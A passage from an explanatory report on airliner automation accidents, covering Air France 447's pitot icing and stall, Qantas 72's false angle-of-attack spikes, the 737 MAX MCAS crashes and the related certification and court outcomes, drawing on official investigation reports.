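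| Asiana 214 | The NTSB asked for a review of the 777's automatic speed control and for research on low-energy warnings | The NTSB asked for clearer manuals and better training on the autothrottle |

Warnings and manual changes come first because they are quick. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* records that airlines were warned within a month of the Strasbourg crash. After the Nagoya crash, the FAA gave airlines 10 days to revise the flight manual and 60 days to modify the computers, while France allowed up to 24 months for the computers.

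Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission doubted that training would be enough. It argued that people think less clearly in an emergency, and that routine training can only partly prepare them for functions they hardly ever use. It wanted Airbus to reconsider the logic, the displays and the warnings. The experiment with the 737 pilots supports the commission's doubt, since most of them had flown the aircraft for hundreds of hours and still did not know how it would behave in an abandoned take-off.

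### Surprises since then

More recent surveys suggest that surprises are frequent but usually harmless. De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise*, and the pilots reported about three surprises a year each. Fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. In *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, 145 pilots reported about two mode confusions a year, and less experienced pilots were more likely to have them. Pilots can report only the surprises they noticed, so both surveys miss the undetected ones, which are the most dangerous.

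Pilots also understand some automated functions much better than others. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected events. Depending on the event, 19% to 86% of the answers were complete and correct.

Pilots still have trouble with go-arounds. The Flight Safety Foundation reported a survey of 831 pilots at French and British airlines in which 60% had had difficulty with a go-around, most often in levelling off at the right height or managing the automation. More than half of the pilots had flown fewer than nine go-arounds in their airline careers.

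Airbus' *Inappropriate V/S Target during Autoflight Mode Reversion* describes a recent case on an A320. The crew was too high on an approach and selected a descent of 2,600 feet per minute, then went around. While the autopilot was levelling off at the selected 3,000 feet, they changed the target altitude to 5,000 feet. This made the autopilot revert to vertical-speed mode, which normally continues at the aircraft's current rate. But the panel kept a selected rate in memory for 45 seconds, and the autopilot used the stored rate instead. With the engines at high thrust, the aircraft pitched down and began to descend at 2,600 feet per minute.

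Three clicks, a box around the mode and flashing bars on the display signalled the change. The crew still took 24 seconds from the start of the pitch-down to realise what was happening, and the aircraft descended to 1,400 feet above the ground before climbing again.

Older Airbus models kept the selected rate for only 10 seconds. Airbus lengthened that time so that pilots could prepare an approach earlier, but this also left more time for the mode to change while an old rate was still stored. The display fix after Strasbourg could not have prevented this problem, because the crew had chosen the number correctly for an earlier purpose. Airbus is changing the logic to discard old values. When it published the article, part of the change was already on its larger fly-by-wire aircraft, but it had no date for bringing that part to the A320 family.

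### Airbus's reply

Airbus argues that fly-by-wire should also be judged by the accidents it prevents. Its *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* credits envelope protection with helping to cut fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight by 90% compared with the previous generation of aircraft. Even if protection accounts for only part of that reduction, a few accidents involving confused crews could not outweigh the benefit.

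The Nagoya crash supports the argument in one respect. In normal operation, the A320's computers limit the nose to 30 degrees up, so they would have resisted the steep climb that ended in the stall. The A300-600R that crashed there had only the automatic thrust function, which made the climb worse.

Envelope protection does not address most mode confusion. The Strasbourg aircraft was within its safe range of speed and attitude when it hit the mountain, so the protection did not activate. Preventing that accident required a clearer panel, better checking by the crew or a warning of the ground ahead. All three were possible without fly-by-wire, and Air Inter had gained none of them by adopting it.

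## Air France 447 and other failures long after fly-by-wire entered service

Fly-by-wire airliners had carried passengers for 21 years when an Air France Airbus A330 stalled over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. In normal operation, envelope protection keeps an A330 from stalling even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. But almost all the good service record of fly-by-wire airliners came from flights where the sensors feeding this protection worked.

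Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. Searchers took almost two years to find the wreckage, at a depth of 3,900 metres, but the flight recorders were still readable. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, based its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) on their data.

### How ice takes away the airspeed

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small heated tubes that face forward. Air rushing into the tube raises the pressure there, which engineers call total pressure. Other openings measure static pressure, the pressure of the undisturbed air. From the ratio of the two, computers work out the Mach number, which is the speed as a fraction of the speed of sound:

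Mach = √(5 × [(total pressure / static pressure)^(2/7) − 1])

At Mach 0.8, a normal cruising speed, total pressure is about 1.52 times static pressure. If something blocks the pitot tube, the measured ratio falls towards 1 and the calculated speed towards zero, even though the aircraft has not slowed down.

Ice crystals in high cloud can block a pitot probe without any visible sign. They bounce off the outside, but some enter the tube. When they arrive faster than the heater can melt them and the drain holes can clear them, they form a plug, which usually lasts a minute or two. In the BEA's example of an A330 at 35,000 feet, if the calculated Mach number drops from 0.8 to 0.3, the indicated airspeed drops from 272 to 97 knots. The altimeter reads about 300 feet too low, because the computers use the Mach number to correct the static pressure. They also calculate a tailwind of 249 knots when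 the real wind is a headwind of 30 knots.

The A330 has three airspeed systems, and its flight control computers normally use the middle value. If one value strays from the other two, the computers discard it and average the other two. This works well when a single probe fails, but a cloud of ice crystals can block all three within seconds, so having three gives little protection. When the remaining values disagree too much, or the speed in use falls by more than 30 knots in one second, the computers stop using the airspeed and change the control law.

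### From normal law to alternate law

A control law is the set of rules by which a fly-by-wire computer interprets the pilot's inputs. The A330 has three main levels:

- **Normal law.** Moving the stick forward or back commands a load factor, the force of a manoeuvre in multiples of g. Envelope protection is fully active.
- **Alternate law.** The stick still commands a load factor in pitch, but with fewer protections. Flight 447 entered a version called alternate 2B, which has no protection against stalling and in which sideways stick movements act directly on the roll controls.
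- **Direct law.** The stick sets the position of the control surfaces directly, without protection.

The change has a less obvious effect on the feel of the aircraft. In a conventional airliner, a pilot who lets the speed fall while holding altitude has to pull back more and more, which warns that the aircraft is slowing. An A330 in alternate law adjusts its own controls to hold the load factor, so with too little thrust it can slow down until it stalls without anyone touching the stick.

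This seems to conflict with the ordinary certification rules. According to the BEA, the authorities accepted it under special conditions because they judged that envelope protection made the natural warning unnecessary. That is reasonable in normal law, but in alternate 2B law the pilots had neither the protection nor the warning it had replaced. The BEA thought this might have contributed to the pilot's failure to recognise the approaching stall.

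### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The captain left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began. The co-pilot flying the aircraft, from the right-hand seat, had 2,936 flying hours, and the other co-pilot had 6,547. It was night, and the aircraft was at 35,000 feet in the top of a slightly turbulent cloud layer.

| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The control law changes to alternate. The aircraft rolls right, and the pilot flying moves the stick left and back |
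| 5 and 8 | The stall warning sounds twice, for less than a second each time |
| 11 | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 | The left-hand display shows the correct speed again, 223 knots. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects full thrust and raises the nose |
| about 60 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. The climb soon ends at about 38,000 feet |
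| 92 | The other co-pilot takes control, and the pilot flying takes it back almost at once |
| 97 | The captain returns. Within seconds the stall warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| about 130 | The pilot flying pushes the stick forward, and the stall warning starts again |
| 252 | The ground proximity warning sounds |
| 263 | The recording ends at impact, with the nose 16 degrees up |

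Little of the initial upset came from the weather. In a simulation, an A330 left alone after the autopilot disconnected would have rolled gradually to one side, but its pitch and altitude would hardly have changed. The pilot's inputs instead produced a climb of up to 7,000 feet per minute, far more than the engines could sustain at that height. The aircraft was trading speed for altitude. If thrust and drag cancel out, the exchange is

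(speed after)² = (speed before)² − 2 × g × height gained

An aircraft moving through the air at 460 knots slows to about 380 knots if it climbs 3,000 feet in this way. Flight 447 lost more speed than that because drag rose steeply as the wing's angle of attack increased.

The aircraft also had little room for error, because at Mach 0.8 the stall warning sounds at an angle of attack only about 1.5 degrees above that of normal cruise. Other crews had experienced this narrow margin only as brief stall warnings in turbulence, and most pilots had never flown an airliner by hand at cruising altitude.

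### Why the stall warning stopped when the stall got worse

The A330's stall warning compares the measured angle of attack with a threshold that depends on the Mach number. Small vanes measure the angle by lining up with the airflow, which must be strong enough to move them. To prevent false warnings when the airflow was too weak, the designers had the computers treat the angle of attack as invalid whenever all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, which is slower than an airliner ever goes in normal flight.

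Flight 447 did not literally fly that slowly either. But once its angle of attack passed 40 degrees, air met the forward-facing probes at such a steep angle that they measured far too little pressure. The logic then worked against the pilots:

1. With the nose high and the wing deeply stalled, measured speed fell below 60 knots and the warning stopped.
2. When the pilot pushed the nose down, the angle of attack decreased and the measured speed rose.
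3. The angle-of-attack readings became valid again, and the warning restarted because the wing was still stalled.
4. When the pilot pulled back again, the measured speed fell and the warning stopped.

The pilot flying responded to the returning warning with a nose-up input at least twice. The warning restarted ten times, and every valid angle of attack was 35 degrees or more.

The stall warning's cut-off came too late to explain the crash, though popular accounts often say it does. The warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the BEA thought the aircraft was probably beyond recovery by the time the warning became intermittent. The cut-off did confuse the captain, who returned to the cockpit to hear the warning repeatedly stop and start.

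Ice had interfered with the stall warning earlier, and this may have mattered more. Five seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the wing's angle of attack had passed the warning threshold, and the warning should have sounded for about five seconds. But the iced probes then gave an abnormally low Mach number, which raised the threshold to around 10 degrees and cut the warning off. The crew heard only fragments of it, which were easy to dismiss as false. One pilot asked "what is that?", and neither mentioned a stall.

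### Probes, displays, training and crew

The sequence began with the pitot probes. They met requirements stricter than the certification standard, which did not reflect the temperatures and ice crystals found in high-altitude cloud. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace this model of probe, and the first aircraft got new probes on 30 May, the day before Flight 447 took off. EASA had examined the icing problem and decided not to make the replacement compulsory.

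Blocked probes made the airspeed readings wrong for about the first minute of the emergency. The left-hand display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right-hand display for at most 61. The right-hand display was wrong for longer than necessary because the other co-pilot had switched it to a different source just as the original one was recovering. When the continuous stall warning began, one display already showed the correct speed, and pushing the nose down could still have saved the aircraft.

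The displays did little to help the crew find the cause. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the pilots received no message about it. The central warning screen instead listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. It gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger. The cockpit was also already noisy when the continuous stall warning began, because an altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds.

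The flight director, a pair of crossed bars on the main display that show the pilot where to point the nose, may have made the situation worse. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings disagreed, then returned automatically when two readings matched, in a mode that holds a vertical speed. At one point the target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute. When the continuous stall warning began, the target was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, so following the bars meant raising the nose, although the correct response to the warning was to lower it. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching off the flight director, but the crew never began it. The BEA thought it likely that the bars influenced the pilot flying, though nobody can know how closely he followed them.

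His colleague could not easily see what he was doing. Each pilot of an A330 has a separate sidestick, and moving one does not move the other. In the dark, the second pilot had to work out from the instruments that the aircraft was climbing. He did so, and several times told the pilot flying to descend.

Neither co-pilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had met stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning. Their recent exercise on unreliable airspeed had produced no messages on the warning screen, but Flight 447 produced many. Pilots also learned to associate buffeting, the heavy shaking that began as the stall approached, with both too little and too much speed, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. A minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected,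 the pilot flying said he had the impression that they were going fast. He then cut the thrust and tried to extend the speed brakes.

Training and displays can explain why a crew might misread the situation, but not so well why this pilot kept raising the nose after his colleague had told him to go down. The BEA found his first input fairly easy to understand as a startled reaction, perhaps to the false loss of 300 feet on his altimeter, but could only suggest possible reasons why he persisted. In the thirteen earlier airspeed failures the BEA studied in detail, the aircraft had stayed within their safe range.

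That comparison shows that the crew's actions turned an incident into a disaster. It does not show that the defences were adequate, because none of the earlier crews applied the published procedure either. They avoided a crash mostly by leaving the aircraft roughly as it was. Engineers had classified a total loss of airspeed as "major", a category below hazardous and catastrophic, because they assumed that pilots would first steady the aircraft, then identify the fault and find the right checklist. If surprise prevents the first step, the pilots cannot take the others. The BEA compared this to a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once.

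The pilots had to take over because of the probes, and the aircraft stalled because of the crew's inputs. Because of the displays and training, the airline industry could not count on another crew to do better. The BEA made 41 recommendations, including regular practice in flying by hand near the stall at high altitude. Airlines replaced the probes on similar aircraft and improved training, according to *Air France and Airbus found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (MercoPress, 2026).

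### The French manslaughter case

To convict Air France or Airbus of manslaughter, a French court had to find negligence and a causal link between it and the deaths, according to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026). The alleged failures included poor training and inadequate follow-up of earlier incidents.

A Paris court acquitted both companies in April 2023. It found that they had made mistakes but did not find it certain that these had caused the crash. The prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but then appealed against the acquittal. The appeal trial ran for eight weeks between September and December 2025.

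On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the legal maximum. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* quotes the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, as saying that the lower court had overlooked the "causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". She said the companies could have prevented the accident if they had fully grasped how serious the probe failure was. MercoPress reported that both would appeal. An appeal to France's highest court would address points of law and would not re-examine the events in the cockpit.

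The two courts disagreed mainly about whether the pilots' errors were an independent cause, which would weaken the link to the companies, or a likely result of poor preparation, which would make the errors part of that link. The second view fits the BEA's evidence better, since earlier crews had also failed to use the procedure and doubted the stall warning. The appeal court went further and held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' findings about the pilot's inputs if it is read as a description of how the accident happened, though a court can assign legal responsibility on other grounds.

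### False angles of attack on Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, eight months before the Air France accident, the computers on another A330 accepted bad data instead of rejecting it. Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. This account comes from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

Three identical units on the aircraft supply the computers with speed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack. One of them began to send false values in short spikes. It was probably mislabelling measurements, so that it could send an altitude, for example, as an angle of attack. The unit flagged its attitude data as invalid but sent the false angles of attack as valid. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them false.

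Two minutes later the flight control computers commanded the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 650 feet. At least 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts undone, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

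The computers had a filter against false angles of attack. They normally checked the values from units 1 and 2 against unit 3, then averaged the two. If unit 1 or 2 suddenly disagreed with the others, the computers ignored the new values and used a stored one for 1.2 seconds. A single spike was over by then, but if another arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers returned to live data, they could accept it.

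Invented figures show the effect. Suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and the faulty unit sends 50. The average is then

(50 + 2) / 2 = 26 degrees

That is far beyond the angle at which an airliner's wing stalls. A computer designed to prevent stalls will respond by lowering the nose, which is the wrong thing to do in level cruise.

Airbus had developed this flight control system in 1991 and 1992, and its peer reviews, formal safety assessment, simulations and tests did not reveal the gap in the filter. The maker of the data unit had not foreseen the fault either, and the unit's self-tests were not designed to detect it in air data. Afterwards, Airbus gave crews a procedure for the fault and redesigned the filter, and the unit's maker improved the self-tests.

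### How rare the fault was

The ATSB knew of only three occurrences of the data-spike fault in more than 128 million hours of unit operation, or about one per 43 million hours. The fault caused a pitch-down only on Flight 72, in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the closely related A340. An error in the design led to 119 injuries on that flight, but the investigators classed the effect as hazardous, one step below catastrophic, and found that the rate of pitch-downs was within what the certification rules allowed.

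Two of the three occurrences involved the same unit, in the same aircraft, two years apart. That would be extremely unlikely if every unit were equally likely to fail. The ATSB concluded that a small number of units probably had a marginal hardware weakness. For those units, the risk was far higher than the average of one in 43 million hours. The unit that failed twice had returned to normal after the first occurrence when someone restarted it.

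The large total of flight hours also overstates how thoroughly airlines had tested the filter. The filter's gap could matter only while a unit was sending repeated spikes, which had happened on three known flights, one of which ended in an upset. Tens of millions of hours with healthy units were good evidence that the fault was rare, but almost no evidence of how the computers would respond to it.

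The same reasoning applies to Flight 447. Airlines had flown the A330 for years without learning whether two surprised co-pilots could fly it by hand in alternate law, at high altitude, with no reliable airspeed. Reliable automation had given the co-pilots little practice at this, as one would expect from Bainbridge's argument. In both accidents, rare sensor data made the aircraft depend on a part of the system that normal service had hardly used. That part was a few lines of computer logic on Flight 72 and mainly the crew's knowledge and actions on Flight 447.

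No simple change to the computers would have prevented both accidents. Computers that accept sensor readings too readily may act on false data, as on Flight 72. Stricter checks will make them shut off automatic functions more often and leave the pilots with fewer protections, as on Flight 447. Where several independent sensors are available, comparing them better can reduce both dangers, yet Boeing later let the 737 MAX's MCAS function act on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

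### The A320 software action of November 2025

The ATSB could not establish what had triggered the data spikes. It considered a software bug, a hardware fault, vibration, temperature and radio interference, including signals from a naval transmitter near Learmonth, and judged each unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere might also have struck a chip and changed the data in it. The investigators had too little evidence to tell whether this had happened, partly because such a strike may leave no damage, but they named these strikes as a continuing risk for aircraft electronics.

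Radiation became a concern again seventeen years later. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots and diverted to Tampa, where several people went to hospital. On 28 November Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the A320 family's flight controls. EASA issued an emergency directive the same day about a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, running software version L104. The directive described a malfunction of that computer as a possible contributing factor in the JetBlue incident.

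Airbus said around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Airlines had to act before each aircraft's next passenger flight, and within three days Airbus said that fewer than 100 still needed work. Airbus and EASA were acting on a preliminary assessment of one event, so their quick response does not confirm the proposed cause. Waiting for proof could have exposed passengers to a second event.

On most of the aircraft, airlines only had to reinstall the previous version of the software. If the diagnosis is right, an update introduced the weakness to an aircraft type that had been in service for 37 years.

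## The 737 MAX: how MCAS brought down two aircraft

On Qantas Flight 72, the computers had three angle-of-attack sensors to compare, and a false reading still moved the controls. The Boeing 737 MAX, certified nine years later, had a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) that could tilt the whole horizontal stabiliser because of a reading from one sensor, without comparing it with another. On two flights less than five months apart, false readings caused MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down until the crew lost control, and 346 people died.

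The main source on the first crash is KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). KNKT is Indonesia's transport safety committee.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX's engines have larger fans than those of earlier 737s. A 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing mounted the new engines higher and further forward. The engine casings produce little lift in normal flight but more at a large angle of attack. Because they are well ahead of the centre of gravity, this lift pushes the nose up.

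Without changes, the pull needed on the 737 MAX's control column would have become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. US rules do not allow this, because a pilot could then raise the nose too far without noticing. Boeing changed the aerodynamics a little and added MCAS, which tilts the stabiliser nose-down so that the pilot has to keep pulling. MCAS was meant to correct how the aircraft handled, whereas envelope protection on an Airbus prevents the stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

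### What the function did

As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS worked as follows:

1. It could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.
2. One of two flight control computers was in charge on each flight, and it used only the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side. The left computer took charge after power-up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight.
3. If the measured angle passed a threshold, which depended on the Mach number, MCAS tilted the stabiliser nose-down at about 0.27 degrees per second. The largest movement, 2.5 degrees, took a little over nine seconds.
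4. Once the measured angle had fallen far enough, MCAS returned the stabiliser to its earlier position.
5. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. This also reset the function. Five seconds later, if the measured angle was still too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

If a sensor was stuck at a high value, the fourth step never happened, and every use of the trim switches prepared the next activation. A pilot who did not trim at all would have faced only one. A pilot who trimmed too little each time ended up further out of trim after every cycle:

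added mis-trim per cycle = MCAS nose-down movement − pilot's nose-up trim

The stabiliser can tilt only 4.2 degrees nose-down from neutral, so two full MCAS activations without correction were enough to reach the limit.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stops any electric nose-down trim. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active.

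### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing first assessed the danger of an unwanted activation in late 2012, when MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Pilots tested the failure in a simulator, and Boeing classified it as "major", the category for failures that significantly reduce safety margins or significantly increase workload.

Flight tests later showed that the MAX needed more correction from MCAS near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit on MCAS's stabiliser movement to 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers and left it at about 0.65 degrees at high ones. The force on a stabiliser grows with the square of the airspeed, so at half the speed the stabiliser has to move about four times as far for the same effect.

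Boeing kept the classification because its engineers reasoned that the high-speed case was the most dangerous and had hardly changed. KNKT is inconsistent on whether anyone flew the new low-speed case in a simulator. It reports in one passage that pilots evaluated the case and rated it "minor", and in another that Boeing never simulated the 2.5-degree movement.

The simulations left out most of what a crew would face. Boeing moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding MCAS a false angle of attack, so the pilots did not get the other warnings that a bad sensor sets off. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed the pilot would fully correct the trim each time.

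The classification mattered because a major failure is allowed to occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, compared with once in 10 million for a hazardous one. Boeing counted 25 stick-shaker activations on 737s in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, mostly because of angle-of-attack failures. That is about one in 10 million hours, well within the limit for a major failure but right at the limit for a hazardous one. A hazardous rating would also have required a fault tree, an analysis of which combinations of faults can cause the failure, and the single sensor would have stood out in it.

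Boeing updated a description of the system and told the FAA's flight-test staff about the change, but did not update the safety assessment of the stabiliser. The FAA's flight-control specialists may therefore never have learned of the larger movement.

### Lion Air Flight 610

Flight 610 took off from Jakarta at 06:20 on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. Mechanics had fitted the left sensor the day before, after a workshop in Florida had repaired it. Investigators showed that if a technician there left a measuring instrument in the wrong mode, both the sensor's outputs could have the same error, and the workshop's tests would not reveal it. A check during installation should have caught the error, but the engineer did not record the values.

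The captain's stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway and continued for most of the flight. The displays showed messages that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. A message that the angle-of-attack readings disagreed would have been more useful, but a software error had restricted it to aircraft with an optional display that only about 20% of airlines had bought. Boeing had discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a fix for 2020.

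Two minutes after take-off, the flaps were fully retracted, and MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain asked for the flaps to be partly extended again, which stopped MCAS, though he had no way of knowing why. Two and a half minutes later the flaps were retracted again, and the cockpit voice recorder picked up no discussion of the change.

MCAS then activated 21 times in just over five minutes. Each time, the pilots trimmed the nose back up for three to nine seconds, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet. Meanwhile, the first officer was working on the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which had taken him more than three and a half minutes to find and start. The checklist could hardly have helped. Pilots were supposed to compare airspeeds once the aircraft was stable and in trim, and to distrust the readings if they differed by more than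 20 knots, but the difference was about 15 knots.

The captain then handed over control without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The table shows the last minute, with trim measured in degrees from fully nose-down.

| Seconds before the recording ended | MCAS trims nose-down for | First officer then trims nose-up for | Lowest trim recorded | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | – |
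| 39 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 | 65 pounds |
| 27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds |
| 1 | until the end | – | – | – |

The pull on the control column reached 103 pounds, although the rules allow at most 75 for a short two-handed effort. By then the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

Flight 610's speed made the mis-trim more dangerous. The aircraft flew at around 300 knots close to sea level, which is less than Mach 0.5. MCAS limited the size of its stabiliser movements by Mach number, so it could still make large ones. But air is denser near sea level, so a given tilt of the stabiliser produced more force than in a normal cruise at 35,000 feet.

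### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

After the Jakarta crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin pointing pilots to an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that keeps moving without a command. In this procedure, the pilot switches off the electric trim and moves the stabiliser by hand, using a wheel in the cockpit.

On 10 March 2019 another MAX took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people aboard. According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary findings, both angle-of-attack sensors worked normally during the take-off run. Shortly afterwards the left one reached 74.5 degrees while the right one showed 15.3. The left stick shaker started, and the left and right airspeed and altitude readings began to differ, as they had at Jakarta.

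After the autopilot disconnected, the computer commanded nose-down trim four times. The crew countered with electric trim, then carried out the runaway procedure and switched off the electric trim. Trimming by hand did not work. The load on a badly trimmed stabiliser rises steeply with speed and can make the trim wheel very hard to turn.

Only three of the four MCAS commands moved the stabiliser, presumably because one came while the electric trim was switched off. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the crew failed to recover from the last pitch-down, so they had probably switched the trim back on by then. The aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off.

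### Three seconds

Boeing's assessment followed FAA guidance that a crew would respond to a change in flight condition within three seconds. On Flight 610, the captain responded to the first activation in under two seconds by pulling back on the column. This would have interrupted the trim on an earlier 737, but on the MAX the stabiliser kept moving. He used the trim switches only after ten seconds, and after eight seconds the second time.

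Boeing's estimate of pilots' reaction time was roughly right, but its assumptions about what they would do next were wrong. It expected them to trim until they no longer had to pull on the control column. It also expected them to treat any continuing movement as a runaway stabiliser, but MCAS did not look like one because it stopped when the pilot trimmed, then began again after five seconds. Pilots also knew that the speed trim system often moves the stabiliser during a normal climb. The stick shaker may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning.

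The pilots had no other way to recognise MCAS, because their manuals and training did not mention it. In March 2016, the same month it expanded the function's authority, Boeing proposed to the FAA that the manual leave it out, arguing that it worked in the background and that crews would not normally encounter it. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft with the same fault needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the solution.

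In December 2018 investigators recreated the failure in Boeing's engineering simulator. Crews who countered each MCAS activation with the trim switches could control the aircraft, and the runaway stabilizer procedure solved the problem. When crews trimmed only briefly, as the first officer had done, they could no longer hold altitude by pulling on the column. After two full activations without any trimming, one participant called the column "too heavy". These pilots knew what was coming, so the trials show how much force pilots needed but not how quickly an unprepared crew would have understood the failure.

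### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

Investigators largely agree about the role of MCAS but not about the pilots' role. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by a false angle-of-attack reading. Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022) quotes the head of the investigation blaming Boeing for not disclosing MCAS's problems early enough.

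The American and French investigators then published separate comments, a step that Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments* calls highly unusual. The NTSB (2023) objected that the report paid too little attention to human performance. The BEA (2023) accepted the analysis of MCAS but criticised the treatment of the crew's actions after the sensor's vane broke and before MCAS activated. The BEA's one-line summary of the accident, in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, lists "inappropriate" crew actions during that period.

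Both sides had a stake in the findings. The NTSB represented the country that had built and certified the aircraft, and the Ethiopian bureau belongs to a government that owns the airline. The BEA's position is the most convincing because it separates what happened before MCAS activated from what happened after. Before activation, the crew faced a false stall warning and conflicting instrument readings, and their response affected the aircraft's later speed and trim. That response is worth studying, but it does not justify Boeing's assessment, which relied on an average crew to contain the failure.

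KNKT, the Indonesian investigation agency, criticised the first officer's handling of the aircraft, the captain's silence about the trim and the poor coordination between them. It still concluded that a design in which one faulty sensor could create this situation was unacceptable.

### How much of this was new

False stall warnings were familiar. Apart from the Lion Air flight of the previous evening, Boeing had records of 29 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the stick shaker had activated. Twenty-one of those flights turned back, three diverted, four continued to their destination, and the outcome of one is unclear. None of the aircraft had MCAS. Runaway trim was also familiar, and pilots of the previous 737 had to memorise the procedure for it. At Nagoya in 1994, a crew pushed the controls one way while an automatic system moved the stabiliser the other way.

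The two accidents best fit one of the three meanings of "outside prior accident experience", a new combination with the crew, although here one part, the sensor, was faulty. MCAS worked as specified, but it turned a known sensor fault into a series of trim movements that pilots had not learned to recognise, while other alarms were competing for their attention.

Boeing could have foreseen this. It knew that angle-of-attack sensors fail, and its staff had discussed repeated MCAS activation. KNKT thought the company should have assessed how a sensor failure would affect MCAS. How crews would behave was less familiar, but Boeing could have investigated that before the first delivery by giving ordinary airline pilots a false sensor reading in a simulator, along with all the alarms it would trigger.

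### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. When the Indonesian report came out in 2019, Boeing announced three changes to MCAS, along with new manuals and training:

- **Two sensors.** MCAS activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree. A difference of 21 degrees, as on Flight 610, would keep it off.
- **One activation.** It responds only once to a false angle of attack, so the mis-trim cannot build up from cycle to cycle.
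- **Limited authority.** The pilot can always overcome its movement by pulling on the column.

Any one of these would probably have saved Flight 610. The second and third also protect against both sensors giving the same wrong value, which the first cannot do.

With only two sensors, the computer cannot determine which one is right when they disagree, so it has to leave MCAS off. Without MCAS, the controls become lighter near a stall. This would matter only if a pilot were flying by hand close to a stall on the same flight as a sensor failure, which is much rarer than a sensor failure alone.

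## Certifying a changed aircraft as a version of an old one

The FAA certified the 737 MAX by amending the type certificate it had first issued for the 737 in 1967, rather than issuing a new one. Boeing applied for the amendment in June 2012, and the FAA approved the MAX 8 in March 2017. The industry calls a new version of an already certified aircraft a derivative.

To approve a derivative, the aviation authority must make separate decisions about which safety rules the changed aircraft has to meet and how much extra training pilots of the older version need before they fly it.

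### The changed product rule

A manufacturer needs a new certificate only if a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again. That test comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate*. For anything smaller, the changed product rule determines which requirements apply. The current text, in the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, works as follows:

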